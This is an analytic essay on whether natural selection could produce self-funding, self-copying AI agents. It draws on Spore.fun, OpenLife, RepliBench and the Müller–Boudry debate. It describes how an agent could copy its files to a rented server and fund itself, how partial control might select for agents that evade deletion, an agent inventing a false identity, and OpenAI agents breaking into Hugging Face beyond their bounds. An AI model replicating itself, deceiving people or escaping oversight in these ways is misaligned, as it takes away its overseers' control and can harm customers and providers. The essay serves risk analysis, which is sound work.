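Hendrycks also considers whether evolution might make AI cooperative, as it has made some animals, but doubts that people would benefit. Returning favours makes sense for an AI only while people have something to offer it. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives, would lead AI systems to help one another. Selection between groups would favour mixed groups of people and AI only if the people made those groups more successful. He puts more hope in deliberate measures, such as carefully designed training objectives, but warns that agents often find ways to earn a reward without doing what the designers wanted.

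The worked example supports only part of this argument. If selfishness means spreading one's own information, the thrifty agent is selfish, but so is anything else that selection favours. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, describes selfish traits more narrowly, as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Neither agent in the example needs such a trait, because both sell work that customers want and the one with lower costs wins.

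Hendrycks's point about rule-breaking is stronger. Suppose a dishonest version of the thrifty agent skips some promised checks and raises its surplus from 1.5 to 1.8 units a week. At 3 units per copy, it produces 0.6 copies a week, while the honest version produces 0.5. If cheating also brings a 10% chance each week that a provider closes its account, the two versions grow at about the same rate. The dishonest version outgrows the honest one only if the risk is lower than that. A capable agent could keep the risk down by choosing when to cheat, but a weak one may cheat indiscriminately, so having more options could easily make it worse off.

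*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, more reassuringly, that organisms evolved a drive to acquire as many resources as possible and keep them from others because they had to compete, whereas AI is selected for being useful. The example casts doubt on the claim about organisms, because competition can favour an agent that acquires less. AI is selected for usefulness only while people do the selecting and can recognise what is useful. *The Selfish Machine* similarly objects to Hendrycks that intelligent people who choose which AI systems survive may prefer docile ones, but it agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

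Ramsey and Tao (2026) argue that selfishness is not the source of the danger. The thrifty lineage could be an example. Its members are honest, each use little computing power and take nothing without permission. If customers never ran out, the lineage would still have about a million members after 40 weeks, together spending more than 500,000 units a week on computing that other people might want. Members could also pay a struggling relative's bills, which would make the lineage less selfish and might help it survive shortages.

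This disagreement is partly about words, since Hendrycks counts an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless as often behaving selfishly, even without intent. But the wording affects what people would look for. Every agent in the thrifty lineage would pass a test for ruthless or deceptive behaviour, while a check on whether agents cover their own costs and launch funded copies would catch the lineage at its first copy, in week 2.

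## What happens when agents must pay for their own computing?

Suppose a bookkeeping agent saves $0.50 a day after paying for its base model, server and fees. If it runs for 30 days before something such as a closed account stops it, it saves $15 in total. If a copy costs $10 to set up, the agent can pay for 1.5 copies on average. If 60% of copies are viable, it leaves 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 viable copies. If 80% are viable, it leaves 1.2.

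The agent covers its own costs in both cases, but if it leaves 0.9 viable copies on average, its lineage shrinks by a tenth each generation and dies out. The decline can take a while to show, because such a lineage has an average of ten members, including the founder, before it ends. At 1.2 copies the lineage can grow, but if a provider raised its prices by only nine cents a day, the same agent would leave slightly less than one viable copy.

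### Why luck ends most small lineages

An agent that leaves 1.2 viable copies on average may leave three or none. If viable copies arise independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and about 30% of lineages end with their founder because it leaves no viable copy (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30).

Others end later. Let q be the chance that a single founder's lineage eventually ends. That happens only if the lineage of every one of the founder's copies ends, and each of those also has a chance q of ending. With Poisson-distributed copies, this gives:

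q = e^(−1.2 × (1 − q))

The solution is q ≈ 0.69, so about 69% of single founders' lineages end by chance, even though the average lineage grows.

| Average viable copies per agent | Chance that a single founder's lineage ends |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 42% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 6% |

The same odds apply to a useful mutation. If a rewording raised an agent's average number of viable copies from 0.9 to 1.2, its lineage would still die out 69% of the time. The mutation would have to arise about three times, on average, before a lineage lasted.

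Starting with more agents makes it much more likely that at least one lineage survives. With ten founders, the chance that every lineage ends is about 2% if their failures are independent. They may not be independent, because ten agents with the same provider could lose their accounts on the same day.

A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* suggested that a parent with one unit of cryptocurrency divide it among 100 copies to limit losses to scams. But a copy with very little money may run out before it finds a customer. If the bookkeeping agent spent $5 on each copy instead of $10, it could buy three copies, but it would be no better off if the share of viable copies fell from 80% to 40%.

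Owners may also take a share of the surplus. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own money, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy sends the developer part of its surplus. They expect the two that pay the developer to appear first. In the example, a 20% cut would leave the agent with $0.40 a day and 0.96 viable copies, too few to sustain the lineage.

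The surplus is also likely to shrink as a lineage grows. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay in Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that competition among agents would drive the pay for online odd jobs down to subsistence level. A lineage that depended on this work would stop growing once each agent could afford only one viable copy.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun made language model agents pay for their own computing with real money. A team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, launched it in December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the blockchain and interviewed the developers.

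Each agent ran on hardware that hid its passwords even from the machine's owner. Its life went as follows:

1. The agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly to speculate, and promoted it on the social network X.
2. Money from the token went into the agent's treasury, which paid the rent for its computing.
3. If the market valued the agent's tokens at $500,000 in total, a built-in routine created a child. The child received a wallet, a new token and its parent's settings, with random changes to details such as how often it posted.
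4. If the agent missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, it shut itself down, and its remaining money went into a common fund.

All the agents used the same base model, so they could differ only in their settings and memories. The original agent had two children, and the family reached a fifth generation:

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
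| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

By 18 May 2025, the original agent was still running, but none of its descendants were. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000. If the agent could have converted the full wallet balance to cash, it could have paid to run a model at $1 an hour for about 13 years.

Much of an agent's success seems to have depended on speculation. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" when the first two children, Adam and Eve, appeared that large sums flowed into their tokens almost at once. The market for meme coins later slumped. Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced fitness more than any trait in the agents' original design. An agent's creation date may have mattered more than anything it inherited, and it could not pass that date on to its offspring.

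"Snipers", who were bots or human traders, did further damage. They watched the publicly visible wallets that paid for new tokens and bought up each child's tokens the moment they went on sale. This left ordinary buyers with nothing and drained the market for the child's token. Hu and Rong write that sniping wiped out the first generation. They presumably mean the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent survived.

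The developers' first fix spread a parent's money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but legitimate buyers complained. The next version tried tokens one at a time, abandoned any with suspicious early buying, and published a token's address only once the buying looked normal. Hu and Rong compare this arms race to Tierra, but people wrote these defences, whereas resistance to parasites in Tierra arose by mutation.

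Outsiders could also change an agent through its memory. Each agent stored every reply and mention it received on X, and these influenced its later posts. Trolls repeated an insult so often that one agent began to repeat it. A copy that inherited this memory would also inherit the insult, as a mutation that benefited no agent in the lineage.

Adam and Eve started with identical code and different experiences. About two weeks later, a developer proposed adding "community DNA" (suggestions from people) to their children. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the two agents' memories and to randomness in the base model. One pair isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed, because the same agent might have answered differently if asked again.

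The split became heritable only because Marvin Tong, who led the project, turned the two answers into separate rules. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, and many would die while a few succeeded spectacularly. Eve's would accept human proposals, limit how much any one person could contribute, and set aside money for running costs.

Spore.fun is therefore weak evidence that blind selection can produce resource seeking. Its designers gave the first agent a way to raise money and a routine for copying itself, so neither had to evolve. They repaired the launches when the lineage was about to fail, and they kept a switch that could end any agent. X could also suspend the agents' accounts. Selection could at most have adjusted habits such as posting frequency, and we can't tell whether it did because there was no control group in which agents were copied at random.

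The trial shows how a lineage can depend on a single source of income. People bought the tokens expecting the price to rise, not to support the agents as an owner would or to pay for work, and they left when they no longer expected a rise. Qu and colleagues find the same weakness in most agents that hold their own cryptocurrency.

### Copying 50 kilobytes of text

Spore.fun's agents came with a copying routine, but an agent like OpenClaw might be able to copy itself without one. In *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026), a writer called eggsyntax argues that such agents could spread before language models can copy their own weights.

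Copying an OpenClaw agent requires only its own 50 kilobytes of files, because the copy can rent the same base model and download the rest of the software for free. Even if those files grew to a megabyte, a slow home connection could upload them in about a second. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, a million times as much, and AI companies guard such files.

In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to create a server, installs OpenClaw, copies over SOUL.md and its other files, and starts the new agent. The same steps would be more worrying if the user had stopped watching the agent or the new server were outside anyone's control.

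Money is harder for an agent to get than a server. Some hosts offer a free basic service, and a user may have left the agent a credit card number or a browser logged in to a payment account. Beyond that, the agent would have to earn money. eggsyntax lists online odd jobs, prediction markets, new tokens, entertainment, donations, scams and other agents as possible sources. Many attempts fail and some appear to succeed, but hype makes the successes hard to verify, since people also sell guides to making money with OpenClaw. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, discusses research suggesting that some agents could avoid paying for computing by using other people's infrastructure.

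According to the essay, once such agents are spreading, selection is likely to make them better at spreading and more inclined to do it. The essay describes them as less dangerous than models that copy their own weights, partly because an agent that rents its base model depends on the provider.

One commenter objected that only the best models, with a lot of text in their working memory, make effective OpenClaw agents, and that these cost too much for scams to fund on any scale. This is a serious problem for a weak lineage, because a cheaper model lowers running costs but is also likely to lower the share of copies that work. In the opening example, if switching to a cheaper model raised the surplus from $0.50 to $0.70 a day but cut the share of viable copies from 80% to 45%, the lineage would die out.

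In the same discussion, eggsyntax estimated a less than 20% chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026, not counting scams that people start. One reason was that freely downloadable models were still poor at long tasks, so a few companies could cut off most of these agents. That reason weakens as downloadable models improve.

### Do self-funding agents cover their costs?

The largest claims concern the Automaton, the agent template that shuts down when its wallet is empty. Its creator, Sigil Wen, said in February 2026 that thousands of these agents were running, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He also said that he loaded $1,000 of server credits at a time, which agents used up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Either he was subsidising the agents or he was buying capacity that they then paid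 for, and only the second would be consistent with agents covering their costs.

He would not say which agents were profitable because, he said, traders keep successful methods to themselves. He expected most to fail and a few to do very well. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Fortune Cat, an agent on his cloud service, reported having about $7.61 in credits left after running for more than 230 hours. With that balance, it could have been earning money or slowly spending its owner's deposit.

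Even if Automatons became more profitable over time, selection might not be the cause. They regularly check the project's public code for new versions and decide whether to upgrade. An improvement written by a person could therefore spread to thousands of unrelated agents in a day.

*OpenLife* reports much fuller results. Its six agents received $600 each, and none earned enough to continue before the money ran out. From 9 May 2026, the researchers kept the agents going with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and put on sale. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside an assigned task, and it would cover eight hours at $15 a day.

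Sami also published its own accounts, as samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. The $50 came from one client, who wanted a bot built. Two publishing sites then banned or suspended the agent, a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another listing brought no work. The $2,370 is a stated budget of $30 a day multiplied by 79 days, not an audited cost, and that daily budget is higher than the allowance in the researchers' paper. At either rate, the income was a tiny fraction of the spending.

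In August 2026, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeated a claim from X that five of the six agents had shut down and sami was supporting itself. The researchers themselves reported that the agents were relying on the allowance, which contradicts the claim at least up to mid-June.

*OpenLife* gives two reasons for the poor earnings. The agents were good at tasks people gave them, but much worse at finding tasks that would help them survive. Websites also required phone numbers and proof that the user was human. People had to create the agents' accounts and repair their failures, so even an agent with a surplus would still have needed their help.

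Blind selection could easily improve one trait seen in the trial, the interval between an agent's wake-ups. At first, the software woke an agent every five minutes, and each wake-up cost a few cents even if the agent went straight back to sleep. At three cents each, these wake-ups would cost $8.64 a day, compared with $1.44 for waking every half hour. The researchers lengthened the interval themselves, but it is a single number in the settings, so a random change could also lengthen it. Among agents that paid their own bills, those with a longer interval would last longer.

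Build or Die, a commercial service, lets people fund an agent and watch it try to survive. Its maker wrote on Product Hunt that 13 of the first 23 agents had died. One of them had spent $11 a day on its base model and lasted less than a week, while a surviving agent had built 35 browser games to try to earn revenue. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* later listed 66 dead agents, including one that died while looking for some e-mails in the wrong directory.

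These counts are a poor measure of the agents' earnings. Users stopped some of the agents, and others may be alive only because they have not yet spent their deposits. Unless somebody copies the survivors' files, the deaths are what Godfrey-Smith calls culling.

Having less to spend can also change how an agent behaves, even when its files stay the same. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra gave two agents the same instructions to earn money or "die". Another language model simulated the internet they used. Chopra told one agent it had 10,000 tokens of text left to spend and the other that it had a million. The agent with the smaller budget ruled out anything that looked expensive and refused to cheat. The one with the larger budget tried many sites and invented a name, address and work history, but neither agent earned anything.

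Both agents suspected that they were in a simulation, and each was run only once, so the difference in honesty may be due to chance. But if a starting balance can affect honesty, an agent that inherits money from a rich parent might resemble that parent partly because of the money, which would inflate estimates of heritability.

### Tests of obtaining money and computing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025, to measure the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. They cover agents that rent their base model as well as models that copy their own weights.

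AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing, and worse at setting up a copy on the new computer and keeping their access to it.

This seems to conflict with the real trials, in which earning money was the main obstacle. The results probably differ because the tests are simplified. Getting through a payment process is much easier than finding customers week after week who will pay more than the work costs. AISI cautions that success in the tests does not guarantee success in real conditions.

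An agent that rents its model can skip the stage of obtaining weights, but not the later stages, where the models were weakest.

Models have improved since those tests. In 2026, Palisade Research reported that language models in its own tests had copied themselves, including their weights, from one computer to another.

AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Blind selection doesn't require spontaneous attempts, but something has to start the copying, such as an owner's script or an instruction in the agent's files.

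### Has a self-sustaining lineage appeared?

No public source appears to have documented a self-sustaining lineage by December 2026, although the most direct accounts date from that summer or earlier. Qu and colleagues noted in April that no agent yet met their full definition of self-sovereignty, which includes covering its own costs, spreading and adapting. Hyperdimensional reached a similar conclusion after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Those agents acted without permission, but they kept running on OpenAI's computers and did not look for others to run on.

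Documenting such a lineage would require payment records for an agent and several generations of its copies. The records would have to show that customers' money covered every bill, including the cost of each new copy, after people had stopped helping. Showing that blind selection produced the lineage would also require evidence such as early versions of the files and a comparison with agents copied at random.

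The lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that none exists. A successful agent would have commercial reasons to avoid publicity, and eggsyntax points out that from the outside it would look like any other web application that calls a language model. Such agents might also stay rare for a long time. If each bookkeeping agent left an average of 1.2 viable copies at the end of its 30 days, a lineage that survived a year would have about 27 members on average.

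## How far does the comparison with wild organisms hold?

No lineage of self-sustaining agents has been documented, so people who want to predict how such agents would behave mostly reason from organisms, and they disagree about which organisms to use. Rats and dairy cows, for example, both depend on people, but rats take human food without permission, while farmers decide which cows breed. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control.

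### Why some biologists worry about weak AI

The current dispute began in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They use the term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. This could include whole agents or smaller pieces, such as prompts and adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves. Prompts and adapters evolve if people keep copying and editing the versions that work.

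The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives Promptbreeder and AutoML-Zero as examples of the paper's breeder scenarios, in which people control selection and copying. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations until they rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody sets the selection criteria.

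Müller and his co-authors think some current research is moving from breeding towards an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming problems. The new versions can also become better at writing further versions. Boudry objects that people chose the programming tests, and that an agent's scores largely determine whether it has offspring. He seems right about this case, because an agent that spent its time renting servers would gain nothing in that system and would probably score worse.

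The paper also argues that AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but can manipulate a much more intelligent host. Organisms can also do harm without manipulation, as cyanobacteria did when the oxygen they released as they grew made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. The thrifty lineage in the earlier example could do similar harm by using up computing power.

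Rabies is a less convincing example of danger from something new, because the virus has a very long history of infecting mammals. Boudry makes a similar objection to the paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment", arguing that the coronavirus behind the pandemic came from a lineage that had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection for spreading. Müller and colleagues accept in reply that evolvable AI may be only at the first steps. They say they meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases arise and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

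An agent's base model has already learned from human text how to persuade people and how to rent a server, so a lineage of agents doesn't have to evolve those abilities. It could therefore become dangerous much earlier in its evolution than a virus could.

The paper's largest claim is that AI may bring a major transition in evolution, a reorganisation of life that creates new forms of heredity and new kinds of individual. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years. Müller and his co-authors do not say that another has begun. The Brighter Side of News reports that they note that people still maintain AI systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

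### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that knowing a population meets Lewontin's conditions is not enough to predict what will evolve. They build on Godfrey-Smith's later idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a clear case, copying is accurate but not perfect, variants differ by small steps, fitness changes smoothly from one variant to the next, and success depends more on individuals' traits than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply but don't mutate. Spore.fun was also fairly marginal, since an agent's creation date may have affected its success more than anything in its files.

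For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference between AI and wild organisms is foresight. Engineers can guide variation and, more importantly, decide which versions to keep. Dog breeders have worked with whatever mutations arose, but they have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so most breeds are friendly. Domestication doesn't always make animals safe, though, because some breeders want fighting dogs and select for aggression.

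AI companies are domesticating their models in the same sense. GPT-4 did not make slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild until one became GPT-5. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks, who predicted selfish AI, of switching between definitions of natural selection. They agree that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they think his prediction also requires selection to be blind.

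They don't think market competition makes selection blind. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and a disaster can help to ruin an airline. Competition has this effect when customers can see the failures. In the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, nobody checked the answers, and accuracy fell to 10%.

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would be feral, and selection could produce the dangerous traits that Hendrycks describes. They add that feral AI might not evolve blindly, since intelligent systems could plan their own descendants. Weak agents plan too poorly to do this, so they are the feral agents most likely to evolve blindly.

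The thousand agents in the invoice example show that someone can control copying without choosing which traits are copied. Darwin described an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which breeders keep the animals they like best and so change the breed without meaning to. The maintenance script is a more extreme case because the owner never looked at the agents.

| | Somebody chooses the trait | Nobody chooses the trait |
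|---|---|---|
| **People control copying** | A breeder selects calm dogs | A script copies whichever agents are still running |
| **People don't control copying** | Capable AI systems design their own successors | Feral agents compete for money and servers |

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies best to the calm dogs. With the script, resource seeking could spread even if no agent escaped. The owner could still end it within a minute by deleting the agents, which nobody could do with a feral population.

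### What does selection act on?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed similar arguments independently of Boudry. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) points out that training keeps adjustments to a model's weights that reduce its errors, while researchers keep the network designs, training methods and data that lead to useful models. Neither kind of selection depends on whether a particular system kept running.

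Animals inherit every gene through an unbroken chain of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation comes before everything else. An animal that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations, but when a language model is trained, even a useless intermediate version provides information about how to adjust the weights.

Many AI applications also lack an individual that could survive. Dozens of models may start up for one task, pass work to one another and shut down when the task is finished. Drexler concludes that AI systems don't develop an animal's drives by default, even if they can imitate people who have them. He worries more that selection for pleasing people will produce systems that harm us by giving us what we appear to want, as social media feeds have.

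This is convincing for base models, but less so for agents that pay their own bills. When an Automaton's wallet is empty, the whole agent stops. If somebody then copies the survivors' files, selection is acting on whole running systems. Drexler allows for this in a note that lists economic pressure among the possible causes of self-preserving behaviour and adds "beware!" He thinks such risks result from particular designs and conditions, which people can change.

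Drexler also points out that domestication tends to make animals less fit for the wild. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their ancestors but need people to manage them. Müller and his co-authors doubt that AI will follow this pattern. Giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and evade control. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent with a browser and a bank account can use extra ability in many ways.

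Useful traits other than intelligence could also make agents harder to control. Anyone who runs a thousand cheap agents will prefer those that restart after a crash, renew their own servers and rarely need help. These traits save the owner work, but they would also help an agent keep running without an owner. Domestication could therefore make agents better able to survive in the wild, even if they never became more intelligent.

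Müller and his co-authors also argue that free copying of models and agent templates looks more like ecology than husbandry, because so many people do the selecting. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes select for different traits. That is a good answer for traits on which tastes differ, but nearly every owner wants agents that are cheap and need little attention, so thousands of independent breeders could still select for the same traits.

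### The July 2026 exchange

Boudry takes evolution seriously as a source of danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls it strange that debates about AI risk pay so little attention to natural selection, a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mainly about how close such a process is. In July, PNAS published his short commentary with their reply, and he continued the argument on his own site.

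Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that language models have no interests of their own, so their deception is only apparent. He uses "interests" in a technical sense that does not require consciousness. A moth with deceptive wing markings understands nothing, but the genes for those markings have interests because their future frequency depends on whether the markings work. He says a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

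This claim seems too strong even for commercial models, since a model that flatters its users may keep more customers and stay in service longer. It also doesn't hold for agent files that are under selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, a prompt spread if its agents did well, so the prompts had interests in the same sense as the moth's genes. The base model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no interest in the outcome, because it ran every agent whichever prompts won. Whether an AI system has interests may therefore depend on which part of it we mean.

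Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. But the origin matters if we want to know what selection has done, and Boudry reasonably asks for evidence that deceptive agents have outcompeted honest ones over many generations. No experiment described so far provides it. He adds that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models. Retraining protects against a deceptive base model, but it doesn't change written instructions that happen to make an honest model mislead customers.

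Müller and colleagues warn that breeding can go wrong even if people keep control of it. As systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 jobs, a breeder who watches it do 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A thousand copies of that agent, each doing ten jobs a day, would cause about one disaster a day.

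Boudry replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But dog breeders couldn't watch a puppy for a week and then make a thousand exact copies of it. Boudry's paper with Friederich also includes an example that supports the other side. Breeders who controlled their plants' reproduction still sometimes produced poisonous varieties of crops such as potatoes, when a dormant gene became active again.

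Boudry and Friederich are right that not knowing how a system works doesn't by itself favour selfishness. That ignorance does make it harder to notice a harmful trait that spreads along with a useful one. More thorough selection won't help if the breeder's test measures the wrong thing. In a model by Lo and Zhao, agents that tried more variants against a mistaken target only reached the wrong behaviour faster.

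In a letter to PNAS that joined the exchange, Rana and Singh suggest that developers of high-impact agents record each agent's ancestry, including changes to its prompts, memory and tools. If developers discovered a harmful habit in one agent, they could use these records to look for the change that introduced it and find the other agents that had inherited it.

Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They go further and argue that, because society could collapse, people must act on the worst case within the range of expert opinion. The declaration's wording is more moderate because it covers only cost-effective measures, and judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires considering its cost.

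Boudry thinks precaution has sometimes done harm. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged pollution from fossil fuels, and the decision by some countries to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but doubts that machine learning experts are the right people to judge whether AI will have drives of its own.

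The two sides disagree less about policy than about principle, and both would ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild. Such a ban would do little harm, because few people have a legitimate use for an agent that copies itself beyond their control. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also call for absolute and complete central control over AI reproduction. This could do far more harm, since it might end the free distribution of open models, so it needs stronger evidence than the ban does.

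Müller and colleagues cite the self-copying experiments mentioned earlier as evidence that feral AI is near. A commenter on Boudry's rejoinder cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The August investigation by the evaluator METR shows that OpenAI's agents exceeded their bounds, and it describes them cooperating in an attack. It does not show copies inheriting differences and multiplying according to their success, which selection would require.

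### Where agents differ from organisms

Slow generations, small populations and dependence on a provider would make feral agents less threatening than bacteria with similar habits, but being able to borrow easily from one another would make them more threatening. Blurred boundaries between individuals and sudden changes of base model could increase or reduce the threat.

**Generation time.** When agents fund themselves, how fast they evolve is limited by how quickly they can save money for copies, even though computers copy files almost instantly. The bookkeeping agent in the earlier example saves $0.50 a day, so it needs 20 days to afford a $10 copy.

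Suppose one agent in a thousand has a habit that makes it leave 1.2 times as many copies as the others. The ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it grows 1.2-fold each generation, so the habit reaches half the population after about 38 generations.

| Population | Length of a generation | Time for 38 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing bacteria | 20 minutes | 13 hours |
| Agents that an owner's script copies every hour | 1 hour | A day and a half |
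| Bookkeeping agents that fund their own copies | 20 days | 2 years |
| Dogs | 2 years | 76 years |

In this example, agents with an owner evolve 480 times as fast as agents that support themselves. If a lineage ever begins to support itself without an owner, most of its useful habits may therefore have evolved while an owner was still paying for it. Agents that write and test several versions of themselves would need fewer generations, although Lo and Zhao calculate that the benefit of writing more versions levels off for hard problems.

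**Population size.** A few drops of bacterial culture can contain a billion cells. Pilgrim and colleagues' populations had 20 agents, and Spore.fun's whole family had 14. In populations this small, luck overwhelms modest advantages. A standard formula from population genetics gives the chance that a new variant, starting in a single individual, eventually takes over:

| Population | Variant with no advantage | Variant that leaves 1% more copies |
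|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

With 20 agents, the better variant is hardly more likely to take over than a useless one, but with 10,000 it is about 200 times as likely. Populations of that size are technically possible. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that roughly 10,000 agents worked at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. But OpenAI paid for all of them, whereas a feral lineage would have to grow to that size on its own income.

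**Boundaries between individuals.** An agent's boundaries are less clear than an animal's. A dog has one body, which dies all at once, but an agent may start 30 helpers for an afternoon and pay them from a wallet that it shares with ten other agents. The helpers are a little like an animal's body cells, which do the work but leave no descendants of their own, and the agent's folder is like the animal's eggs or sperm.

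If the shared wallet runs out, all 11 agents stop together, so selection acts on the group. Ten such groups count as ten individuals rather than 110, and chance has more influence in a smaller population. Selection is even weaker if agents keep changing groups, because a successful group then has no offspring that resemble it. In the temporary systems that Drexler describes, selection among agents may have nothing to act on.

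But blurred boundaries could also hide a lineage. An observer counting running programs might see thousands of short-lived helpers but miss the one folder that kept being copied.

**Mixing between lineages.** An agent can install a skill from an unrelated agent in seconds, whereas bats, as Drexler notes, cannot borrow feathers from birds. Boudry and Friederich see this as a reason to expect natural selection to have less influence on AI, because lines of descent become mixed. Müller and his co-authors compare it to the way bacteria pass antibiotic resistance to other strains, which speeds up evolution.

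If every agent installs the same invoicing skill within a day, the agents no longer differ in how they send invoices, so selection among them can't improve that trait. But a useful skill can outlive the agent that wrote it, so selection acts on skills as well as on agents, much as it acts on resistance genes that move between bacteria.

Borrowing can also close gaps in the fitness landscape. In the earlier example, the abilities to start a copy and to fund it were useful only together, so a lineage needed about 10,000 rewordings to get both at once. If agents share a public library of skills, different agents can develop the two abilities, after about 100 rewordings each. Neither ability has to help the agent that develops it, because the library keeps it until another agent installs both. For weak agents, this may increase the threat more than any other difference from animals.

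**Dependence on a host.** An agent that rents its base model depends on the provider much as a virus depends on a cell. A virus may infect another host before it kills the first, but a single provider may be able to cut off a whole lineage of agents on the same day. Agents that can switch providers or run a downloaded model are less vulnerable to this.

Boudry is reassured that parasites almost never wipe out the populations they live on. That makes extinction less likely but still allows a great deal of damage. Selection also doesn't reliably protect the host. If agents send so much spam that customers abandon a marketplace, the agents that sent none lose their income too, so restraint gives them no advantage over the spammers.

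A rented model also keeps the traits it learned in training. A commenter on Boudry's essay about the brooms pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors. Selection could remove such traits from dogs over enough generations, but a lineage that rents its base model cannot change the weights. Any reluctance to cheat that the model learned in training would therefore remain, although different instructions could weaken its influence.

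A wild animal keeps the same brain for life, but an agent can keep its memories while its provider replaces the base model. Boudry and Friederich regard such abrupt changes as another way AI evolution departs from the small steps of a clearly Darwinian process.

Replacing the underlying model can interrupt selection before a habit has spread far. If a provider replaces its model every year, the bookkeeping agents complete only about 18 generations on each model. In that time, the habit that began in one agent in a thousand would reach 2.6% of the population. Billing before starting work would probably be just as useful on the next model, so selection could continue from there, but a habit that made up for a particular weakness in the old model might immediately become useless.

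But a new model can also supply missing abilities. A lineage that runs a downloaded model can avoid these interruptions by keeping that model indefinitely, although it would then have to compete for work against agents whose models keep improving.

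## Would partial control select for agents that are harder to remove?

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape that control.

They compare this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose an infection consists of a billion bacteria, and a hundred of them have a mutation that lets them survive a drug. The drug kills almost all the others, which leaves the hundred with little competition. Their offspring inherit the mutation, so when the infection grows back, nearly every cell is resistant. Similarly, if a hosting company deletes most runaway agents but tends to miss those with a particular line in their files, that line will become more common.

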